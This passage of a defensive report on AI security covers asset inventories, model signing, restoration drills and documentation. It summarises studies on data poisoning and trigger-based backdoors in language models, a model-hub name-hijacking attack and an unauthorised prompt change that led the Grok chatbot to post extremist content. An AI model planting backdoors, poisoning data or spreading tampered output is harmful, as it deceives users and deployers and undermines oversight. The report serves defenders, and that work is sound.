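That result makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed the same tests. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that ran inside a Linux environment on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary. It detected an intermittently active agent in about a third of scans. If scans were independent, eight in a row would all miss such an agent only about 4% of the time. But the agent and the scanner both ran on regular schedules, and detection depended on how those schedules lined up, so scanning at random times would be safer. Because the study used one workstation and synthetic agents, it shows what kinds of agent a scan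 can find, but not how many agents a company has.

Agents also create new items to inventory, including scripts, scheduled tasks and further agents. In a simple model by Canale and Soulis, if there are X unapproved items this month and A people using unapproved agents, there will be (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA unapproved items next month. δ is the share of items that disappear each month, ρ is how many items each user's agents create, φ is the share of items that are themselves agentic, and σ is how many new items each of those creates. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of unapproved items grows exponentially.

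Canale and Soulis illustrate the model with invented numbers, in which each user's agents create half an item a month and σφ is 0.10. If 5% of items disappear each month, the stock grows without limit. If 15% disappear, it levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10), or ten items per user. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so nobody can say whether any real company is past the threshold. The model still shows that a yearly search may be too slow, because a company can deliberately retire only the items it has found.

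### Estimating how many services are missing

A company can estimate how many AI services it has by applying a method called capture-recapture to two ways of searching for them. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch carries a mark.

Suppose a company finds 60 AI services in its network logs and 45 in its expense and sign-on records, with 27 services in both. The logs therefore contain 27 of the 45 services in the other records, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all the services in use, then 60 is 60% of the total:

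60 × 45 / 27 = 100

The company knows of 60 + 45 − 27 = 78 services, so about 22 remain undiscovered. Because the counts are small, chance alone makes the total uncertain. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 82 to 116 services if the method's assumptions hold.

The most important assumption is that a service's presence in one set of records is independent of its presence in the other. This is rarely true of shadow AI. A free chatbot that someone opens on a personal phone does not appear in the company's logs, expenses or sign-on records. If the company really uses 140 services and 40 are of this kind, the counts are still 60, 45 and 27 and the estimate is still 100, but 62 services are unseen instead of 22. When both methods miss the same tools, the estimate is too low, so it is best to treat 100 as a minimum.

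Poor matching raises the estimate instead. A service may be listed as "OpenAI" on an invoice and "ChatGPT" in the log. If the company misses three such matches, the overlap falls from 27 to 24 and the estimate rises to about 113. Both sets of records should also cover the same months, because a service that everyone dropped in May cannot appear in June's logs.

A search that uses a different method can test the estimate. For example, the company might interview one department in depth and find 20 services. If only ten of them are among the 78 it already knows, it probably knows about half of the services staff use, not 78%.

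### Owners, dependencies and permissions

Every record needs an owner who has the authority to switch the asset off. It is safest to record a role, the person who currently holds it and a deputy, because people change jobs more often than companies abolish roles. CISA also recommends naming people who oversee the inventory itself. They need to notice when an asset's owner has left, even if they don't understand the asset.

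Dependencies should be searchable in both directions, so that the shop can find the datasets behind its assistant and every model trained on a given dataset. The record of an asset's permissions should cover what it can do as well as what it is supposed to do. The refund tool, for example, is supposed to issue refunds but has access to the whole payment system. Ordinary security monitoring may not reveal such access. *ADR* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on agents, explains that this monitoring captures activity in files and programs but not the tools an agent calls. The shop therefore has to read the permissions from the settings of each tool and account.

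The shop's finished records might look like this, in shortened form:

| Asset | Version and location | Owner | Depends on | Can do or contains | Value to shop | Value to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live assistant | Release 12, cloud | Head of support | All assets below except the test copy | Talks to the public | High | High |
| Test copy | Release 7, spare office server | None found | Old weights, refund tool | Can issue refunds | None | High |
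| Fine-tuned weights | Version 3, model store | Data team lead | Base model, both sets of conversations | Determines the answers | High | Medium |
| Open-weight base model | Version 2, model store | Data team lead | Outside developer | Anyone can download it | Medium | Low |
| Support conversations | March copy, data store | Data team lead | Ticket system | Customers' personal data | Medium | High |
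| Public conversations | February copy, data store | Data team lead | Public collection | Text by strangers | Low | Medium |
| System prompt | Version 9, code repository | Support product manager | None | Sets the 100-euro limit | High | Medium |
| Manuals and return policies | Nightly copy, database | Product information team | Company website | Text that the model treats as fact | High | Medium |
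| Outside model | Supplier's current version | Head of engineering | API key | Receives customer questions | Medium | Medium |
| API key | Secrets store, expires in March | Operations lead | Supplier account | Can run up charges | Medium | High |
| Order look-up tool | Version 5, cloud | Orders team lead | Order database | Reads names and addresses | High | High |
| Refund tool | Version 4, cloud | Payments team lead | Payment library | Full access to payments, needs refunds only | High | High |
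| Ticket tool | Version 2, cloud | Head of support | Ticket system | Opens tickets | Medium | Low |
| Conversation logs | Last 90 days, cloud | Operations lead | Live assistant | Customers' personal data | Medium | High |

### Ranking by two kinds of value

The draft profile by Megas and colleagues ranks AI assets by how critical they are, how they affect the organisation's mission and how sensitive their data is, which are mostly measures of value to the organisation. The shop should also consider each asset's value to an attacker. Nobody at the shop would miss the test copy, so a ranking by business value would put it last, yet an intruder could use it to pay out refunds with little risk of being noticed. Attackers do target AI systems. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations in its study had suffered a breach that targeted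 AI models or applications.

The shop should keep the two scores separate and use the higher one to decide how soon to check an asset. Averaging them would put the test copy at the bottom of the list, level with the ticket tool. If too many assets score high, the shop can start with those that strangers can reach and that can also move money or read personal data. Those would be the live assistant, the refund tool and, if its server accepts outside connections, the test copy.

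Datasets are harder to score than servers. Megas and colleagues say that AI needs new classifications because training data affects both how a system works and how vulnerable it is. The public conversations are worth little to the shop and contain no secrets, but they are valuable to an attacker who can change them before the shop trains on them.

### Updates and removal

CISA wants an inventory update whenever somebody adds or removes a device, even during an emergency change. For AI, the list of triggers is longer:

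- a new or retrained model
- a change to a dataset or prompt
- a new tool connection, or new permissions for an existing one
- a new, replaced or cancelled key
- the departure of an owner
- a notice that a supplier is changing or withdrawing a model

People forget such updates when they are busy, so it helps to build them into work that has to happen anyway. The shop's release software could block any model that lacks an inventory identifier from going into service, and the personnel department's leaving checklist could include a search for the departing employee's assets. Changes that start outside the company, such as a software vendor turning on an AI feature by default, can be caught only by repeating the searches on a schedule.

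To retire an AI asset, an organization should first cancel its keys and permissions, then stop the running copies and delete or archive the files. It should mark the record as retired only after checking each of these steps. If someone marks the record first, the asset drops off everyone's list while it still works. Canale and Soulis found leftover folders from three AI tools that were no longer installed on their test workstation, so uninstalling a program does not always remove everything.

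The shop should keep a retired model's record and add the date of retirement. If researchers report next year that a dataset was poisoned, the shop will want to know whether the retired model was trained on it, because the new model may have been trained on the old one's conversations.

### How inventories fail

Ownership usually goes out of date first. If the developer who built the refund tool has changed jobs but is still listed as its owner, the record looks complete but doesn't help staff reach the right person when the tool fails on a Saturday night. The shop can find such records by comparing the owners with the current staff list every week. Other warning signs are one manager owning 80 assets, or someone having confirmed every record on the same afternoon. Asking a few owners each month to name the last change to their asset will reveal more than asking owners to tick a box once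 a year.

Duplicate records appear when two searches find the same asset under different names. They inflate the asset count, and they are dangerous when the organization updates one record and an incident team reads the other. Two model records with the same hash, or two services with the same network address, are probably one asset. The organization should merge them and keep the old name as an alias, or the next search will create the duplicate again. However, two running copies of the same weights are separate deployments, and merging their records would hide one of them.

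A discovery tool can also add assets to the inventory that don't exist. An earlier version of Agent Detector reported traces of a coding agent that nobody had installed, because another product had started using the same folder. These tools depend on catalogues of names, folders and addresses that change monthly. They can also fail silently, so a laptop that has sent no scan results for more than a day needs checking.

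A good inventory is a target because an intruder can learn from it which tool can move money, where the unguarded copy is and whose name to use in a fake email. Canale and Soulis note that MITRE, an American research organisation, includes searching for the settings of AI agents in its public catalogue of attack techniques. An inventory would save an attacker that search. The shop should let each team read only the records it needs, give the incident team access to all of them, and log who reads what. An export of the whole list at three in the morning should set off an alert. The shop can also add a record for a key that unlocks nothing, and treat any attempt to use that key as a sign that someone has stolen the list.

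## Verifying models and datasets and restoring a trusted version

The shop's inventory lists its open-weight base model as version 2 and gives the location of the copy. The shop can use this entry to find the files, but not to confirm that they are the ones it chose. Someone may have altered them after the download, or the download may have delivered different files.

### Why a name is not an identity

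Developers usually get open-weight models from a hub, a website where people publish models and datasets. On the hub Hugging Face, programs request a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that once a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the same account name, upload a model under the old model name and supply it to every program that still requests the original.

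After a plain deletion, programs that request the model fail, so the fault is visible. The problem is harder to notice after a company takeover. If the buyer moves the models to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and programs keep working. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and programs receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

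Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both listed models whose publishers no longer existed. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each service, uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their servers, and deployed it. On both services, this gave them access to the environment running the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They removed the hidden code and report no criminal use of the technique. Google now scans daily for models with missing publishers, but the risk remains for anyone who fetches a model by name alone.

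The simplest protection is to request an exact revision, identified by a long code that Hugging Face assigns to each saved state of a model. An attacker's new repository would not contain that revision, so the download should fail. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pre-trained models and found that only 47 (12%) specified a version. This figure may overstate the protection because it includes version tags, which a repository's owner can move to different files. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano advise scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls.

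Models behind an outside API have the same problem. Suppliers often offer both a general name, which they periodically switch to a newer model, and a dated version that stays fixed. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that the weights, built-in prompts and safety filters behind the general name can all change without notice. The shop's inventory has this weakness because it lists the outside model as "supplier's current version". The shop can request a dated version instead, but it cannot hash a model it never receives, so its best check is to send the same test questions every week and investigate if the answers change.

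### Hashing and signing a model

The shop's base model consists of seven files. Four hold the weights, one holds the configuration, one holds the rules for splitting text into units the model can read, and one is a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the customer's question in the format the model expects. To verify them, the shop would:

1. Download the exact revision into a folder that no live system uses, check the publisher's signature if there is one, and scan the files for malicious code.
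2. Compute a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
3. List the name, size and hash of every file in a manifest, always in the same order. A hash of the manifest then identifies the whole model, and the shop can put it in the inventory.
4. Sign the manifest with a private key, which only the shop holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
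5. Before loading the model, confirm that the signature is valid and comes from a signer the shop has approved.
6. Recompute the hashes of the files on disk and compare them with the manifest. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or unlisted, refuse to load the model.

Without the signature, the hashes would mainly detect accidental changes. An intruder who can replace a weight file can usually also replace a list of hashes stored next to it, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new list without the private key.

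*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing each file of a larger model separately, so that computers can process several files at once and users can check only the ones they need. It advises verifying a model after download and again just before loading, because someone could alter it in between. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on language models with long inputs, shows that the check before loading is practical. The researchers recorded the revision, file sizes and hashes of their models, and every program recomputes the hashes before loading a model and stops if one differs.

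One of the *ASCENT* models takes up 15.2 gigabytes in four files. At one gigabyte a second, hashing it would take about 15 seconds, a delay the shop could accept each time its assistant starts. A one-terabyte model would take nearly 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes checking such models at every stage on ordinary processors as impractical, and proposes hashing them on the graphics chips that run them.

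The same steps work for a dataset, but the shop first has to export a fixed copy. New support conversations arrive every hour, so a hash of the live database would quickly be out of date. The export should always list the conversations in the same order, because changing the order changes the hash.

### What a match proves

A matching hash shows that the files have the same bytes as when someone computed the hash. A valid signature also shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed the list of hashes. Neither shows that the model is safe or that its training data were clean. If the publisher trained the model on poisoned conversations and then signed it, both checks will still pass.

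The checks also cover only the files in the manifest. Many publishers sign the weights but leave out templates and settings, which they expect people to edit. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap and notes that signing and verifying the entire bundle prevents it. So the shop's manifest should include the chat template, even though it is only a small text file.

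Signing leaves a bigger gap when people run a different model from the one the publisher signed. Many users run quantized models, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A third party often makes the quantized copy, and the original publisher's signature does not cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but this proves only who made it, and a dishonest maker could sign a tampered copy. To verify that the copy matches the original model, a user would have to repeat the conversion from the original weights and get exactly the same file.

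In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether outsiders could do that for the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 repositories they assessed recorded everything their test required. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, but there was no description of the software environment used to make the quantized copy. GGUF has no field for this information, which partly explains why no repository recorded everything required.

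A trial on eight files from four of the repositories was more encouraging. Liu and Tsai reproduced one file exactly using only the details on the model's page. They reproduced seven once they added two missing details: a software setting that affects how the processor rounds numbers, and the number format used for each part of the model. The same program on the same machine gave identical results every time. The shop could therefore quantize a verified original itself, keep the program and settings it used, and sign the result.

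### Current practice in model signing

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) then described the format. It puts a signed manifest in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change the model. Publishers can sign with ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

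Sigstore lets publishers sign files without having to guard a key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that a publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which shows who signed the file but not which hub distributed it. In interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), many users called Sigstore unsuitable for large enterprises, and some reported that its log does not work on networks cut off from the internet. Organisations with such networks can use their own certificates instead.

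A few large publishers have started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM also signs models, though its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. A signature only helps if someone checks it, which often takes extra work. NVIDIA's deployment software automatically checks downloaded files against their hashes, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the user.

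Google's hub Kaggle experimented with signing models automatically at upload, using the uploader's account as the signer, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). This would spare publishers the work and make it harder to pose as a well-known company. However, if a hub let people reuse abandoned account names, an attacker who registered one might be able to sign models under it. To prevent this, the hub would have to tie signatures to a permanent identifier, such as an account number that it never reissues.

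### Recording what happened during training

A signature on finished weights doesn't show how they were produced. An attestation, a signed statement about how a file was produced, can provide this information. If the team that trained the model writes the attestation, its accuracy depends on the team's honesty and record-keeping. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a prototype platform that trains the model and writes the attestation itself.

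Users upload a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform trains the model in a container (an isolated software environment) and hashes the inputs and the outputs, which include the trained model, its test results and the logs. It also records details of the container, then signs an attestation and an AI bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a particular dataset file was used to train a model.

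Users cannot run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, so the shop could not fine-tune its language model with it.

Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job on average. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs, which took 13.5 seconds, and 0.2% for the longest, which took just under four minutes. But these tests varied only the number of passes through the data, which lengthens training without making the files bigger. Hashing a large language model and its data would take longer because the files are larger.

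The evidence that the platform detects tampering is weaker. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that it reliably detects unauthorised changes, but they support this with an analysis of possible attacks and do not report how many changes they tried or caught. They acknowledge that the platform would not detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format. An attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the process, and one who stole the platform's single signing key could forge its records.

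Other systems rely on a hardware feature called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other software out and can sign a statement about the code running inside it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines such hardware with a log of each step in a model's history. It is designed to detect tampering even by the cloud company that runs the training or the hub that distributes the model, but users have to trust the chips and the operator of the log.

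Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks, but these matter for rented servers. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. They could also get keys that let AI programs run on Nvidia chips without the protection. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud company's staff have, so customers using this hardware still need some trust in the company.

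| Evidence | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| Hash on the publisher's website | The website and the publisher |
| Publisher's signature | The publisher and its protection of the key or account |
| AIBoMGen attestation | The platform's operator, its isolation of jobs and its signing key |
| Atlas attestation | The chip maker, the log's operator and whoever has physical access to the machine |

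### Versioning the whole system

To restore an earlier release, the shop has to know which versions belonged together. Its inventory lists weights version 3, system prompt version 9 and refund tool version 4, all part of release 12 of the assistant. Each release needs a signed record of these versions, along with the datasets, chat template, software libraries, search documents and outside model.

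Version control tools such as Git, which programmers already use for code, also work well for prompts. They handle files of many gigabytes badly, so the shop can store weights and datasets separately and keep only their hashes in Git. Tools such as LakeFS offer similar version control for large datasets. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that LakeFS does not let outside recipients verify where the data came from, but the shop mainly needs it to retrieve its own older copies.

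Restoring only one part can leave the attack in place or create a new fault:

| What the shop restores | What it leaves in place | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | Poisoned training data | The next training run puts the poison back |
| Old weights and training data | An altered return policy in the search database | The assistant gives customers the attacker's text |
| Old system prompt | New weights, fine-tuned with a different prompt | The model may ignore the 100-euro limit |
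| Old refund tool, which reads amounts in euros | New system prompt, which tells the model to send cents | A 20-euro refund pays out 2,000 euros |

Some things should not or cannot go back to their old state. The record of refunds already paid has to stay current, or customers could claim them again. The attacker may have the old keys. An old release may contain a library flaw that the shop has since fixed, so staff have to apply later security updates before the release goes live. The supplier may have withdrawn the old version of the outside model, in which case the shop needs a fallback, such as sending difficult questions to human agents.

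### A restoration drill

Twice a year, the shop could run the recovery test that ETSI's standard calls for, using a separate set of servers and a simulated payment system. In one scenario, an intruder has been able to change files in the model store since 3 May, and release 12 went live on 8 May. The team would:

1. Switch off the refund tool, cancel the assistant's keys and send customers to human agents. Cancelling the keys also disables any forgotten copy that shares them.
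2. Save a copy of the compromised system and its logs for investigators.
3. Pick the latest release that the shop finished and backed up before 3 May. Here that is release 11, from April.
4. Fetch the release record and public key from storage the intruder could not reach, then check the signature and every hash.
5. Build release 11 on a clean server, apply later security updates and issue new keys.
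6. Run a fixed set of tests, including ordinary questions, refund requests above 100 euros and phrases that have tricked the assistant before.
7. Reconnect the refund tool last, with a low payment cap, and watch the first refunds closely.

Someone who did not build the assistant should lead the drill, because a plan that only its developer can follow will fail when the developer is on holiday. The organiser can also change one byte in a backup weight file and add an unlisted file to another backup. If either model loads, the check isn't working. Afterwards the team should write down how long each step took and what was missing. A common problem might be that the team restores the weights in ten minutes but can't find the matching prompt.

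### When hashes, keys and backups fail

CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. If the hashes differ, the team has to explain why. When the model comes from outside, it is better to get the expected hash from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who controls that page can change both the model and the hash.

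Signing a model early does not help if an intruder has already altered it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. The shop therefore has to protect the machines that train and package its models as carefully as it protects its signing key.

Losing the key to an encrypted backup is much worse than losing a signing key, because the backup becomes unreadable. If the shop loses a signing key, old signatures remain valid and it can create a new key for future releases. The shop should keep a spare of the backup key in a separate place and use that spare in the drill.

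If someone steals the signing key, the shop has to stop accepting it and work out which signatures came before the theft. This requires a timestamp from an independent service, or a copy of the old hashes that the thief could not change, because the thief can write any date in the manifest. The shop can then sign the releases it still trusts with a new key. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the risk from stolen keys, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign files. The public log will record those signatures, but someone has to check it to find them.

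A backup can also contain an attacker's changes. Suppose the shop keeps nightly copies for 30 days and discovers that an intruder altered the weights 45 days ago. Every copy then contains the altered weights. The shop could avoid this by keeping a separate copy of each release for at least as long as it uses that model or any model derived from it. These copies should be in storage that nobody can overwrite, under an account that the shop's daily systems do not use.

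Even then, a release that seems good today may later prove to be compromised. If researchers report in August that someone poisoned a public dataset in January, release 11 may be compromised too, even though its hashes still match. The shop may have to go back to an earlier release or retrain without the suspect data, so it should also keep its raw datasets and training code.

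## Documenting models, training data and prompts for security use

To find out whether a poisoned collection went into release 11, the shop needs a record the data team made at the time of training. Model cards and datasheets for datasets are the standard places to keep such a record.

### From fair use to security

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They worried that people would use models for unsuitable purposes, or on groups for whom the models worked badly. A card therefore describes the model's intended use and, where it matters, gives separate test results for different groups. Gebru and colleagues had proposed similar documents for datasets in 2018, naming them after the datasheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's datasheet covers its purpose, its contents, how it was collected and cleaned,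 and who maintains it.

Neither proposal was mainly about attackers, but much of the content is useful against them. The difference is in the detail. Under "training data", a reader worried about fairness wants to know which groups of people appear in the data, while a defender wants to know who could have added to it. The 2019 template also has no heading for guardrails, for the tools a model can call or for how long anyone keeps its logs. NCSC and its partners added some of this in their 2023 guidelines. A team that fills in a standard template will still have to add some headings of its own:

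| Field | What to write | How a defender uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Every source, its version, the time of collection and whether strangers can add to it | To check whether a report of poisoning affects the model |
| Base model | Publisher, exact revision and hash | To check whether a flaw in the original carries over |
| Guardrails | Each rule, and whether the prompt, a filter or a tool enforces it | To see which rules an attacker could talk the model out of |
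| Known failure modes | What triggers them, how often they occur and whether anyone has fixed them | To tell an old fault from a new attack |
| Permissions | What each tool can do, and through which account | To estimate the worst possible damage |
| Retention | How long the organisation keeps logs, data and old versions | To know what evidence still exists |
| Review date | When the next review is due and who will do it | To spot a card that nobody maintains |

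The guardrails entry is easy to get wrong. If the shop's card said "refunds limited to 100 euros", an incident team would assume larger refunds were impossible, even though the refund tool does not enforce the limit.

Teams should also write "unknown" where they don't know something. A blank might mean that the field does not apply, that nobody looked, or that someone looked and found nothing, and the person reading it during an incident cannot tell which.

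### Why the source and the time of collection matter

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer made the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The list of addresses and captions stays the same, so the dataset looks unchanged.

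For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets the researchers priced. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out this kind of attack and found none.

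Their other attack used Wikipedia. Many developers train on its snapshots, which at the time copied the English articles twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the malicious version even if a volunteer reversed the edit an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles this way, though Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably have reduced that.

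A datasheet needs a different date for each attack. For a list of addresses, the team needs to record when it downloaded each item, so that it can compare that time with the date a domain changed owners. One date for the whole dataset may not be enough, since some of the downloads that Carlini and colleagues observed took several weeks. For a snapshot, the team should record which one it used. The download time is nearly useless, because someone who downloads the June snapshot in August gets the June text.

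Hashes give stronger protection for lists. If the maintainer publishes a hash of each image, users can discard any image that has changed. Six datasets added such hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. However, a hash also changes when a website resizes the image. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of those still online. A team may reasonably decide to keep the changed images, but it should record that decision in the datasheet.

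### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Until recently, most researchers expressed the danger of poisoning as a percentage, which made large models seem safer because an attacker would have to supply so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger made the models produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

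The researchers' fine-tuning experiments matter more to the shop, since fine-tuning is the only training it does. In those experiments too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding more genuine conversations to the shop's training data therefore would not have protected it much.

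A useful datasheet describes small data sources in as much detail as large ones. A summary such as "98% licensed text, 2% other" omits the details a defender most needs, because 250 poisoned documents could easily fit in the 2%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Their models had up to 4 billion parameters and ran commands on a computer. The backdoor survived even though all the later training data was clean, and it grew stronger with model size. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer relying on those scores would have had no warning.

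An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They then simulated an attack by replacing those comments with their own text. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove poor-quality pages:

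0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, and getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. But they never posted on a live website, so the estimate does not account for sites that block automated comments. It also covers only one developer's filters.

They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that favoured one brand over another. After instruction tuning, the two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect at the highest dose, while the smallest kept about 40%. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that larger models were more vulnerable. But a general preference for a brand differs from a specific response to a trigger, and later training may well erase one more easily than the other. Until someone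 tests both in the same models, developers shouldn't count on later training to remove the effects of poisoned data.

Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. All three require a team to keep records about individual pages from the start. The shop can do something similar on a small scale by recording who could write in each dataset. Strangers wrote the public conversations and also half of the shop's own support conversations, where an attacker could have inserted text by posing as a customer.

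### Logging changes to prompts

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. Newsday (2025) reported that people who asked Grok about baseball or video games that day got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Nearly two days after the change, xAI published an explanation saying that the change was unauthorised and had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

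xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the employee got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised three measures, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers.

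In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing "deprecated code". Outsiders could see from the public prompts that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). But xAI blamed other instructions, and Willison (2025) found that these did not appear in the published history. He pointed out that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

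Both incidents exposed a weakness that the shop could easily share. If its log records only the changes that go through review, a change that bypasses review leaves no entry. If someone copies prompts into the log by hand, the log may differ from what the assistant is running. To avoid this, the shop could:

1. Require a second person to approve each change to the prompt in the code repository.
2. Let only the release software write prompts to the live assistant, and remove that permission from everyone's personal accounts.
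3. Have the same software write the log entry, with the time, author, approver, reason, and old and new text.
4. Store the log where people who edit prompts cannot alter it.
5. Every few minutes, compare a hash of the prompt in use with the hash of the last approved version, and alert the operations team if they differ.

Many systems insert the date or the customer's name into the prompt, so its hash changes with every conversation. The shop should hash the fixed text before the software adds these details. It should also log the descriptions of the three tools, because the model receives them along with the prompt, and a changed description of the refund tool could be as harmful as a changed prompt.

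Sometimes a prompt has to change at night when no reviewer is awake. The release software could let one person make the change, mark it as unreviewed, and send someone a request to check it in the morning. Without this option, staff will bypass the process.

A log does not help if the reviewer approves a bad change, so the organization should also test the model with a fixed set of questions after every change. Most of the questions should be unrelated to the change. In May, Grok's problem appeared in answers about baseball, so a test limited to South African politics could have missed how far it had spread.

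### How complete documentation is

In July 2022, Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected every card on Hugging Face for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). They found that 60% of the 55,280 models and 72% of the 6,758 datasets had no card. In a random sample of 321 dataset cards, only 18% identified who the data came from, and 21% identified who had assembled the dataset.

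*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), using data from three months later, found model cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, or 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Gaps inside the cards matter more to a defender than missing cards. A section on training appeared in 74.3% of cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. The training sections often gave only technical settings, and about a third described the data, which suggests that roughly a quarter of all cards described training data in that section. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section.

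Liang and colleagues used keyword searches to find model card sections, which shows whether a topic appears but not whether the information is correct. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took only about 40 minutes. However, someone writing a card from public information cannot add a data collection date that the developer never recorded.

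The more recent *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards, with usage information alone appearing under 97 of them. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Because the section names are inconsistent, a company with 30 models from different publishers cannot search all the cards for the same field.

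They then used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models, weighting safety topics most heavily. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The documentation lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety. The exercise cost less than three dollars, so a buyer could repeat it every month. But the scores measure how much a developer has written, not whether it is true. xAI was among the top scorers in the same year that its public prompt history turned out to be incomplete, and the scoring scheme has no item for system prompts.

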